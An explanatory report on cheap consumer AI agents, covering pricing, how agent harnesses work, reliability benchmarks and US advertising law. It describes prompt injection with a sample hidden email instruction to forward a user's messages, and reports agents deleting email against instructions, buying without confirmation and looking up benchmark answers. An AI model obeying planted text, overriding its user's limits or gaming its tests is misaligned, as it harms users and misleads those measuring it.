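# AI agents sold at consumer prices, their reliability and the guardrails they need

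## What a personal AI agent is and what it costs

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks in a person's own accounts. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT only shows the user that text, while an agent can also search a mailbox, fill in a form on a website, move a calendar entry or pay for groceries. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an agent in January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. By December 2026 a person could get one from OpenAI for $20 a month, and from Google or Meta for free.

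The fall in price matters because an agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's. An agent that misreads a request can send the wrong email or buy the wrong ticket in the user's name, whereas a chatbot would just produce a wrong sentence. Google still called its agent "an experimental feature in early development" on the help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* in October 2026, a few weeks before it dropped the subscription requirement.

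### The loop

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs its actions. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. The harness starts by sending it the user's request and a list of available tools, such as "search the calendar" or "click at this point on the screen". The model replies with a proposed action in a fixed format that software can recognise. The harness checks that the agent has permission for the action, runs it, and adds the result to the record of the task. Then it sends the longer record back to the model, which proposes the next action. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of an action, and pauses when the harness has to wait for the user.

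A guardrail is any measure that limits what an agent can do or the harm it can cause, whether in the model, the harness, the contract or the law. Examples include training a model to refuse bank transfers, a spending cap, and a statute that makes the seller pay for errors. How reliably a guardrail works depends partly on where it is applied. A harness without a delete function cannot delete anything, whatever the model proposes, whereas a written instruction not to delete only makes the model less likely to propose a deletion.

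An agent's tools determine what it can reach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a typical set: a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors. A connector lets the agent read or act in a service such as email, a calendar or a payment account. It provides structured data, such as a list of appointments with their dates.

Many websites offer no connector, so the agent also needs to control a browser. The harness gives the model a picture of the page, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the harness carries out the action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes this method for the company's first agent, which worked from the image on the screen with a cursor and a keyboard.

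Google's agent can use two browsers. One is the user's own copy of Chrome, where the agent can open any site the user can, including those where the user is already signed in, as long as the device stays awake. The other runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user shuts the laptop, but it stops at sign-in pages until the user takes over. Google saves the remote browser's login cookies for later sessions, so the agent can stay signed in for some time.

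Such a remote computer is typically a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which the seller runs in the cloud for each user's agent. Meta's agent, Muse, works inside one, and Google assigns each account a hardware-isolated one, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. This keeps a malicious download off the user's laptop but protects the user's mailbox much less, because the connector gives the agent access to the real account from inside the virtual machine.

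The cloud machine also lets the agent work in the background. A user can tell Google's agent to run a task every morning at eight, or whenever a flight is late. But Google warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

Memory is information that the harness stores between sessions and later gives back to the model, such as a preference for morning appointments. OpenAI switched memory off when it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, which *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists as a safety measure. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, do have memory. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported in December that users can ask a dot not to use a piece of information, but they cannot delete individual memories and have to delete the whole dot to clear what it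 retains.

### One errand through the loop

Suppose a user types, "Move my dentist's appointment to a morning next week when I'm free." The steps below show a plausible run, though the exact steps vary with the product and the practice's website. "A stranger's text" means anything that someone other than the user wrote.

| Step | Action the harness runs | Result that goes back to the model | What the agent has read or changed |
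|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the calendar for "dentist" | Thursday, 15:00, and the name of the practice | **Reads private data** |
| 2 | List free mornings next week | Tuesday and Friday | **Reads private data** |
| 3 | Search the mailbox for the practice's confirmation | An email with a link to the booking page | **Reads private data and a stranger's text** |
| 4 | Open the link in the cloud browser | A picture of the page, with a sign-in form | **Reads a stranger's text** |
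| 5 | Sign in, with the user's help or a saved password | The patient's bookings and the open slots | **Reads private data and a stranger's text**; the website receives the login details |
| 6 | Ask the user about Tuesday at 09:40 | "Yes" | Changes nothing; this is an approval request |
| 7 | Click "Confirm" | A notice that the booking has moved | **Changes something** at the practice |
| 8 | Move the calendar entry | The new entry | **Changes something** in the user's account |
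| 9 | Store the preference for mornings | A saved note | **Changes something** in the agent's memory |

The user can undo step 8 by dragging the mouse. Step 7 may be an irreversible action, one that nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense, because another patient can take the old Thursday slot within minutes. Just before it, at step 6, the agent makes an approval request, which means it pauses to ask its user to allow a particular action. It is hard to decide how often an agent should pause, because people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

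Steps 3 to 5 carry a different danger, prompt injection, which is text placed in a web page, email or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. For example, an email that imitates the dental practice could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address.

The harness would add that hidden line to the record along with the real booking details, and the model's next proposal would depend on both. By then the record also holds private data from the calendar and the mailbox, and the agent has tools that can send information out. Sellers train their models to ignore such planted instructions, and Google also restricts browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task. Google says its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks". It warns that an injection could, for example, cause the agent to post private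 information on a public website or forward Gmail messages to an outside service.

Agents can already complete real errands of this type at least some of the time. Josh Woodward, who runs Google's Gemini app, asked his agent to get his car looked at after a warning light came on. By his account, retold in Clubic's *L'agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste et prendre rendez-vous*, the agent found two garages on Google Maps, phoned both at once, introduced itself as an AI and entered the appointment in his calendar, all in under five minutes. This is a single success that the seller chose to publish, so we can't tell from it how often such calls fail. The example also shows that an agent can receive a stranger's words as speech, in this case from whoever answers the phone at the garage.

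### From $200 to nothing

OpenAI's Operator could fill in forms and place orders through a browser in the cloud, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, could use it. In February 2025, OpenAI extended a research tool from that plan to cheaper ones, but not Operator. BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans* reports that the company intended to widen access to Operator once it was confident in the agent's safety and usability at scale. The high price therefore also limited how many people were exposed to the agent's mistakes.

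ChatGPT agent came next, on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with the research tool, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which the company has since marked as outdated, listed buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast among its uses. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) reported that demand from Pro users delayed the cheaper plans by a week, and that the agent reached everyone on the $20 Plus plan on 24 July, with a cap of 40 messages a month. Pro subscribers got 400, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*. On either plan, a message cost 50 cents if the subscriber used the plan for nothing else. BGR's reviewer used one message to ask for a half-marathon and a marathon in Europe no more than two weeks apart. After 23 minutes he had eight half-marathons and seven marathons in every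 combination, but the agent had not checked whether the races were sold out, so he had to use another message for that.

The next drop in price came from outside the large companies. OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, is a free program that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model, which they often pay for by use. Users also had to set the agent's limits themselves, and one OpenClaw agent later deleted email against its user's instructions. In March 2026, the search company Perplexity announced Personal Computer, an agent that runs around the clock on a dedicated Mac Mini. Observers compared it with OpenClaw, but Perplexity charged $200 a month and kept a waiting list, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Personal Computer" promises a tireless AI agent for $200 a month*.

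Google presented its agent, Gemini Spark, in May 2026 and in July extended it from the Ultra plans, at $100 to $200 a month, to the $20 Pro plan in the United States, as Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* reported. On 17 November, Google renamed the agent Tasks and made it free in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. About two weeks later, it extended free access to 190 countries, according to Infobae's *Google amplía el acceso a su agente de IA Gemini Tasks* (2026). Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026 with a free tier and paid tiers at $20 and $100, and expects most people to stay on the free tier, as Asianet Newsable reported.

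OpenAI again started at a high price with dots. It released them to Pro and some business subscribers on 29 September 2026, and the first month of use did not count toward plan limits, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Individuals needed at least the cheapest Pro plan, at $100 a month. OpenAI began a trial with a small group of Plus subscribers on 19 November, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026), and opened dots to Plus subscribers generally on 2 December, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026).

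In 2025 OpenAI took about six months to bring its Operator agent down to the $20 plan. In 2026 it took nine weeks to do the same with its dots. A dot does more than Operator, which worked through requests as the user made them, because it also monitors things between conversations.

The number of people who use these agents is harder to establish, because most published figures measure something else. OpenAI told the press in December 2026 that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, but only some of those subscribers will ever create a dot. Google's figure of "hundreds of millions" of additional eligible users for Tasks counts accounts that could switch it on. Muse has had "millions of downloads", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic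 Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Downloads are closer to a measure of use, but they don't show how often people use the agent. PYMNTS's own research, reported in *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), found that 62% of American consumers expect to shop through an agent at least occasionally within two years.

### Agents on offer, with dates

Terms change from month to month, so each row gives the date its terms applied. The row for dots also draws on OpenAI's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*.

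| Agent and seller | Price per month | Usage limits | What it can act on | Who may have it | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (OpenAI) | In the $20 Plus plan, the Pro plans from $100, and business plans | Daily caps differ between Plus and Pro, figures undisclosed; allowances temporarily larger | Over 4,000 apps; Google, Microsoft and iCloud email and calendars; websites; purchases in the US | Adults on an eligible plan, now also in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland | 2 December 2026; Engadget, Asianet Newsable, Mynavi News |
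| Gemini Tasks (Google) | Free; paid plans raise the limits | Allowance depends on computing used; 15 tasks at once (October) | Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other Google services; some outside apps; websites; phone calls and Google Pay in the US | Adults with a personal account in 190 countries, excluding the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria | 3 December 2026; Infobae, Google, UA.News |
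| Muse (Meta) | Free, $20 or $100 | Paid tiers add computing power | Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Instagram, WhatsApp; connectors that users have the agent build | US residents aged 18 and over | September 2026; Asianet Newsable |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | No extra charge within the $20 Pro plan or the Max plan | Work counts toward the plan's limits | Over 6,000 apps and plugins; websites; purchases through Link and Shop Pay | US subscribers, from a waiting list | October 2026; International Business Times Australia |
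| Personal Computer (Perplexity) | $200, in the Max plan | – | Email, presentations and local apps on a dedicated Mac Mini | Max subscribers, from a waiting list | March 2026; The Decoder |

App counts are only a rough guide to what an agent can do. PYMNTS and Engadget report that dots connects to more than 4,000 apps, while iAfrica reports more than 10,000 plugins. A connection may allow anything from reading a file to placing an order. Websites can also refuse agents, and Yelp and Delta Air Lines have reportedly moved to block several companies' products.

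Anthropic aims Duet at professionals and owners of small businesses, who get clerical help for the same $20. The agent checks the payment service Stripe or the bookkeeping program QuickBooks for unpaid invoices, prepares payroll for review and routes contracts for signature. OpenAI includes dots in Business Standard, its cheaper business plan, and suggests using them to track sales prospects and find discrepancies in departmental budgets. Errors in this work can affect employees and customers as well as the subscriber.

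### What more money buys

A more expensive plan mostly buys more usage. OpenAI sells Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, which differ in how much usage they include, according to *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The $500 plan also provides faster service. The plans differ even less for dots. The agent chooses its models in the same way on the $20 plan as on Pro, Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots at OpenAI, told Engadget. Pro subscribers get a different daily cap and, if eligible, can text the dot. Jobs that a dot hands to ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, count against the plan's ordinary allowance, so a heavy user can reach that limit first.

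Google ties models more closely to price. According to its *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, since October 2026 a personal account without a subscription gets only Flash-Lite, the lightest class of Gemini model, and the AI Plus plan adds the stronger Flash. This rule covers the Gemini apps in general and may not apply to the agent, because Google runs free Tasks on Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Companies do not list stronger safeguards among the things they sell to individuals. Google lists confirmation requests, site restrictions and a mode in which the user takes control of the browser, and does not tie any of them to a plan. In March 2026, Perplexity presented a kill switch and an activity log as features of its $200 service. By December, OpenAI was rolling out a way for $20 subscribers to see and stop current tasks.

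Organisations come closest to buying extra protection. When dots launched, OpenAI left them off by default on its Enterprise plan, so a company had to choose to turn them on. An individual has no administrator to make that choice. By December OpenAI had reversed this, and dots are now on by default for Enterprise customers too.

A more expensive plan can increase the user's exposure to risk, because a larger allowance lets the agent do more unattended work. Google calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk", and this takes the user's own time on both free and paid plans.

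## How reliability is measured and what the measurements show

How closely a user has to supervise an agent depends on how often it fails and in what way. Sellers and researchers usually report only accuracy, the share of tasks the agent completes in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with scoring rules). Because accuracy is an average, two very different agents can have the same figure. One agent with 90% accuracy may fail at the same tenth of its tasks every time, so its user can learn not to give it those tasks. Another may fail at any task one time in ten, so its user has to check everything.

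Reliability means how consistently and predictably an agent succeeds, and how limited its failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, measured it separately from accuracy. The first version, published in February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In both versions, accuracy rose steadily from one generation of models to the next, while reliability improved only a little.

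### Many steps and many attempts

Suppose an agent gets each step of an errand right 95% of the time, a single error ruins the errand, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next. The agent then has a 36% chance of completing a 20-step errand (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To complete nine out of ten such errands, the agent would have to get 99.5% of its steps right. The dentist's appointment in the previous section took nine steps, so the chance of success would be 63% at 95% per step and 91% at 99%.

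By the same formula, the length of task an agent can handle depends on the success rate its user wants. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. For an 80% chance, the task can have at most 22 steps, and for a 90% chance, at most 10. The tasks a seller reports its agent can finish half the time are therefore several times longer than those a user could safely leave to it.

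Repeating a task has a similar effect. An agent that completes a weekly grocery order 90% of the time will complete it eight weeks in a row only 43% of the time, if the weeks are independent. Researchers call the chance that all of k attempts succeed pass^k, a measure Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The older measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the same agent would score above 99.99% over eight attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several versions of some code and keep the one that works, but pass^k suits grocery orders better because the customer receives every order the agent places.

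For real agents, this formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The model receives the result of each action, so an agent that has clicked on the wrong date can correct the mistake. The formula is too pessimistic to the extent that agents do this. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task and completed 13.9% of the tasks. If the steps were independent and no errors were repaired, each step would need a 99.4% chance of being right to produce that result. However, every model whose behaviour the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and fixing them.

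Errors can also make further errors more likely. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that if an agent reads a reworded question slightly differently, it may start a different web search, and the misunderstanding then grows with each later step.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, so failures are concentrated on the harder ones. Of the two agents with 90% accuracy, the one that fails at any task one time in ten has a pass^8 of 43%. The one that always succeeds at nine tenths of its tasks and always fails at the rest has a pass^8 of 90%, because it succeeds in all eight attempts at the tasks it can do. If repeated attempts at the same task are independent, 43% is the lowest possible pass^8 for an agent with 90% average accuracy. Retrying a failed task can help with the first agent but not with the second, which always fails at the same tasks.

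### Four dimensions and twelve measures

To tell such agents apart, Rabanser and colleagues borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control, where engineers have long assessed how often a system fails separately from how badly it fails. They chose four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when given the same task again. Robustness is whether it copes with faults and changed conditions. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, which the researchers define narrowly, is how much harm its failures do.

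The researchers tested the models, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In tau-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

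Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the settings allowed it, the researchers turned off the randomness that models normally use to choose words, which left smaller sources of variation such as rounding and server load. They then repeated the tasks under worse conditions. They reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for rule violations and rated their severity.

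Each of the twelve measures runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges in the table come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists the corrected results for the 15 models on both benchmarks.

| Dimension | Measure | How the researchers compute it | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How far five runs of a task agree on success or failure | 0.55–0.87 |
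| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each type of action are between runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How few changes turn one run's sequence of actions into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
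| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, within groups of tasks with similar confidence | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a successful task has a higher stated confidence than a failed one | 0.54–0.75 |
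| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the worst violation is, in tasks that have one | 0.39–0.88 |

The researchers corrected the first of these measures, outcome consistency, after publication. Each task now scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the scores are averaged over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and so do five failures, because the user knows what to expect in either case. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. In the February version, a statistical error gave zero to every task with mixed results, making agents look less consistent than they were. Four readers independently pointed out the error. On the corrected scale, an agent could reach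 0.85 by giving the same result every time on about three quarters of its tasks and failing once in five runs on the rest.

### How far reliability rose

Princeton University's tracker calculates an agent's overall reliability by averaging its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It keeps safety separate so that a good average cannot hide rare but serious failures. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks and has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and has a reliability of 0.85.

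The gain in reliability looks small next to the gain in accuracy partly because of the scale. Many of the older models already scored near the maximum on robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so that third had little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how far each measure has moved toward a perfect score, and by that comparison reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw scores. Between those two agents, the failure rate falls by about three quarters, from 83.3% to 20.0%, while the distance from perfect reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

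Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench, where the agent has a small set of permitted actions, but barely improved on GAIA, where it works on the open web. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A personal agent works mostly on the open web and in a cluttered mailbox, so the GAIA result is probably more relevant to its user.

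Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. The agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. An order-processing agent, for example, might charge the card before checking the stock on one run and after checking it on another, which matters if something interrupts the task halfway.

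Agents handled broken tools better than changes in wording. A wording score of 0.90 means that an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on the original request succeeds 72% of the time when the request is phrased differently. Consumers will often run into this drop because they don't phrase requests the way a test does.

Predictability may matter most to a user who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which tasks to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54. If a harness paused only when that agent reported low confidence, it would let most of the agent's failures through. Other methods, such as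 having a second model review the record, add delay and cost.

Newer models break fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations are minor. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common kind of violation. A more accurate agent can still break rules more often. One agent with 79.0% accuracy broke a rule in 6% of its tasks, while another with 74.6% accuracy did so in 2%, and its violations were milder on average. Rabanser and colleagues measure risk by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity, and by that measure the more accurate agent is several times riskier.

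The researchers also applied their measures to past accidents. In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. The agent bought some from Instacart for $31.43 without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to get confirmation before purchases. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing the agent's compliance, and whether it takes the same actions on each run, would have revealed the weakness before release. This is plausible if the agent fails to ask for confirmation fairly often. A test with five runs per task could easily miss a weakness that shows up once in several hundred purchases.

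Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for judging products that connect to thousands of apps. The group used one harness for each benchmark, and another might give different results. It also turned off the models' usual randomness, which may have made them look more consistent than they are in daily use. It did not test deliberate attacks such as prompt injection. None of the 15 models is Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which runs Google's free agent.

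The group also found faults in its own test. Agents working on GAIA could reach a file with the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to websites where someone had posted a copy of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both before publishing the final results. A high score in an ordinary benchmark run may include some answers that the agent looked up.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

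The definition of success can change an agent's score even more than the choice of benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026 by a group at XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following written instructions, finding the right amounts in a jumble of receipts, matching them with emails and bank records, and entering everything in an old-fashioned web form. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working, and at one point the agent should notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

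The researchers check the final state of the computer against a list of conditions, on average 27 per task. They give partial credit for the conditions the agent has met and also record whether it has met all of them. For example, an agent that fills out a refund claim but doesn't submit it might meet 26 of 27 equally weighted conditions. It would earn 96% partial credit and no credit for full completion, and the user would get no refund.

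The best result in the June paper came from Claude Opus 4.8, which fully completed 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit in the same run. The table also gives the approximate cost to a user of each finished task, which isn't in the paper. It is the average cost of an attempt divided by the rate of full completion.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per attempt | Cost per finished task |
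|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | about $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | about $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | about $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | about $52 |

One attempt by the best model cost more than three months of a $20 subscription. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks, so their ranking depends on the scoring method. Using more computing power mostly increased partial credit rather than the number of tasks finished.

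OpenAI has since reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for a later model, but that score includes partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with the 20.6% full-completion rate. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests an agent on the same benchmark, defines partial credit as the average of all task scores and full completion as the share of tasks with a perfect score. Full completion can therefore never exceed partial credit, but it can be far lower. An agent with a partial score of 72.6% could have finished nearly three quarters of its tasks or almost none.

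The 54.8% in partial credit is the closer comparison, but even those scores are comparable only if the tasks are the same. The June paper used the 24 June version of the benchmark and all 108 tasks, while *RSIAgent* used the 8 August version and only the 82 tasks that run offline. Anyone comparing two scores has to check the benchmark version, the set of tasks, the step limit and the scoring.

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models shown completed any longer tasks. Partial scores stayed high. The agents could operate the programs well enough, but they forgot conditions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and left out final checks.

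Most errands people give a personal agent are shorter than this. On the first version of OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, Opus 4.8 reached 83.5%. Moving a dentist's appointment is closer to those tasks than to an expense claim. The June results are more relevant to the work sellers offer small businesses, such as payroll or finding discrepancies in a budget, where a half-finished job can be worse than one not started.

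Neither version reproduces the real web completely. *OSWorld 2.0* uses purpose-built copies of 31 websites and web services, including email and banking, because real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. The copies make the test repeatable but remove obstacles that a personal agent meets every day. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast such agents work, lists several newer benchmarks for personal assistants, including ClawBench and MyPCBench. Personal-assistant tasks are shorter, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 needing about 46 steps for an average MyPCBench task, compared with 253 in OSWorld 2.0.

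Measuring whether an agent fully completed a task misses some of the harm it can do. OSWorld added checks for side effects to some of its tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project but published a secret access key along with it. A user who checked only whether the upload had worked would have missed the leak.

### What a rare failure costs

Suppose a user gives an agent 300 tasks a month, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that costs $500, such as booking a non-refundable flight on the wrong date. The expected loss is 300 × 0.001 × $500, or $150 a month, compared with $20 for the subscription.

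The chance of at least one error that loses the user money is 26% in a given month and 97% over a year. So someone who tries the agent for a few weeks will probably like it, and a favourable review after a short trial is weak evidence about this risk. The error rate would have to be one in 7,500 for the expected loss to fall to the price of the subscription.

The agent in this example may still be worth buying. If each task saves the user five minutes, 300 tasks save 25 hours, and many people would pay more than $170 for that. But the $20 subscription is the smaller part of the cost, so a guardrail that halved the losses would save the user more than making the subscription free. A limit in the harness that capped each loss at $50 would reduce the expected loss to $15 without any improvement in the model.

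Benchmarks of the usual size are too small to distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand from one in 7,500. In the Princeton study, each model did 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tau-bench tasks five times under normal conditions, for a total of 955 runs. An error with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each run would not appear in 38% of such tests. Only 130 of the runs are in tau-bench, where agents handle bookings and refunds, and there the chance of missing the error is 88%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without that error. Sellers have records of far more tasks than that, so they are much better placed than outside researchers to measure rare losses.

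### Human error and the pace of improvement

Human assistants make mistakes too, and few employers know how often. A fair test would give people and agents the same errands and count the failures of both. Two people worked through each task in *OSWorld 2.0* from start to finish to make sure it was solvable, but that doesn't tell us how often an ordinary assistant would get it wrong.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a human assistant earns $20 an hour and makes the $500 error once in 10,000 tasks. The expected loss drops to $15 a month, but the 25 hours of work cost $500, for a total of $515. The agent is far cheaper at $170, although it makes the error ten times as often. It loses some or all of this advantage if the errors are larger or if the user has to spend hours checking its work.

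People also tend to fail in ways that others can anticipate. In *New Paper*, a plain-language essay on the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare reliability with what we expect of a good coworker, who says when they are unsure and whose mistakes are usually fixable. An agent that guesses when it should ask falls short of this standard, even if its average score is high. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability matters less when a person reviews the work before it takes effect. An agent that drafts emails for review can be useful at 90% accuracy, but the same accuracy would cause trouble if it sent them unread.

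Good evidence supports the argument from rapid progress. Several developers have reported scores above the human level on a revised version of the first OSWorld, according to *cua-speedrun*. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate a phone, as close to saturated for specialised agents on simple tasks in a single app. Researchers then wrote harder tests, which is one reason the newest scores look low. OpenAI's 72.6% suggests that partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 has also risen since June, though the exact increase is unknown. The mid-2026 results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore probably understate what later models can do.

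Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton address the objection that enough accuracy would make reliability irrelevant. They grant this only in the limiting case, since an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent. They also concede that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms. Agents would reach 100% in about three years if the trend in their February results continued in a straight line, but the researchers don't expect it to. They think that going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on for each further step.

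By one estimate, high-stakes work without supervision requires accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. A user with 300 tasks a month would see 30 failures a month at 90% accuracy, three a month at 99%, about one every three months at 99.9%, and one in roughly 28 years at 99.999%. Accuracy of 99% or 99.9% may be enough for most household errands, since a failed restaurant booking does little harm. If an agent can spend money or delete files, even rare failures could be serious.

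## What sellers have claimed and what they disclose

A trial of a few weeks won't reveal an agent's rare and expensive errors, so most buyers have to rely on what the seller tells them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against sellers who make false or unsupported claims. It has brought cases against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" by subscription, and Air AI, which sold small businesses a replacement for human staff. iPhone buyers sued Apple for advertising Siri assistant features that it had not yet released. All three companies agreed to settle.

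### Evidence before the claim

US advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it, a requirement called substantiation. The FTC explained the rule in a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision. A seller who says that an agent books flights correctly also implies that there is a reason to believe it, and customers would trust the claim less if they knew there was none. A seller without a "reasonable basis" for a claim therefore violates Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Evidence gathered later doesn't undo the violation, although the FTC may decide not to pursue a claim that turned out to be true.

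A seller that advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. When an ad doesn't specify its evidence, the FTC decides how much the seller needs by considering the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable. By these standards, the seller of an agent that spends money should need stronger evidence than the seller of one that suggests recipes. Some of that evidence should cost little to gather, because the harness already keeps a record of each task.

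The rule covers claims that are explicit or reasonably implied, but not statements too vague to be true or false. It doesn't require sellers to publish anything, so a seller can follow it without telling customers how often its agent fails. The FTC asks individual companies for their evidence in private, and expects that these investigations will rarely become public before they end.

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

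DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to write "ironclad" legal demands, prepare small-claims cases and appeal parking tickets. It charged $36 every two months, close to the price of today's agents, and also sold a small-business plan at $49.99 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, when a subscriber wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident and then invited further questions or concerns. It gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings to whatever the subscriber typed. The program then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court case could be costly.

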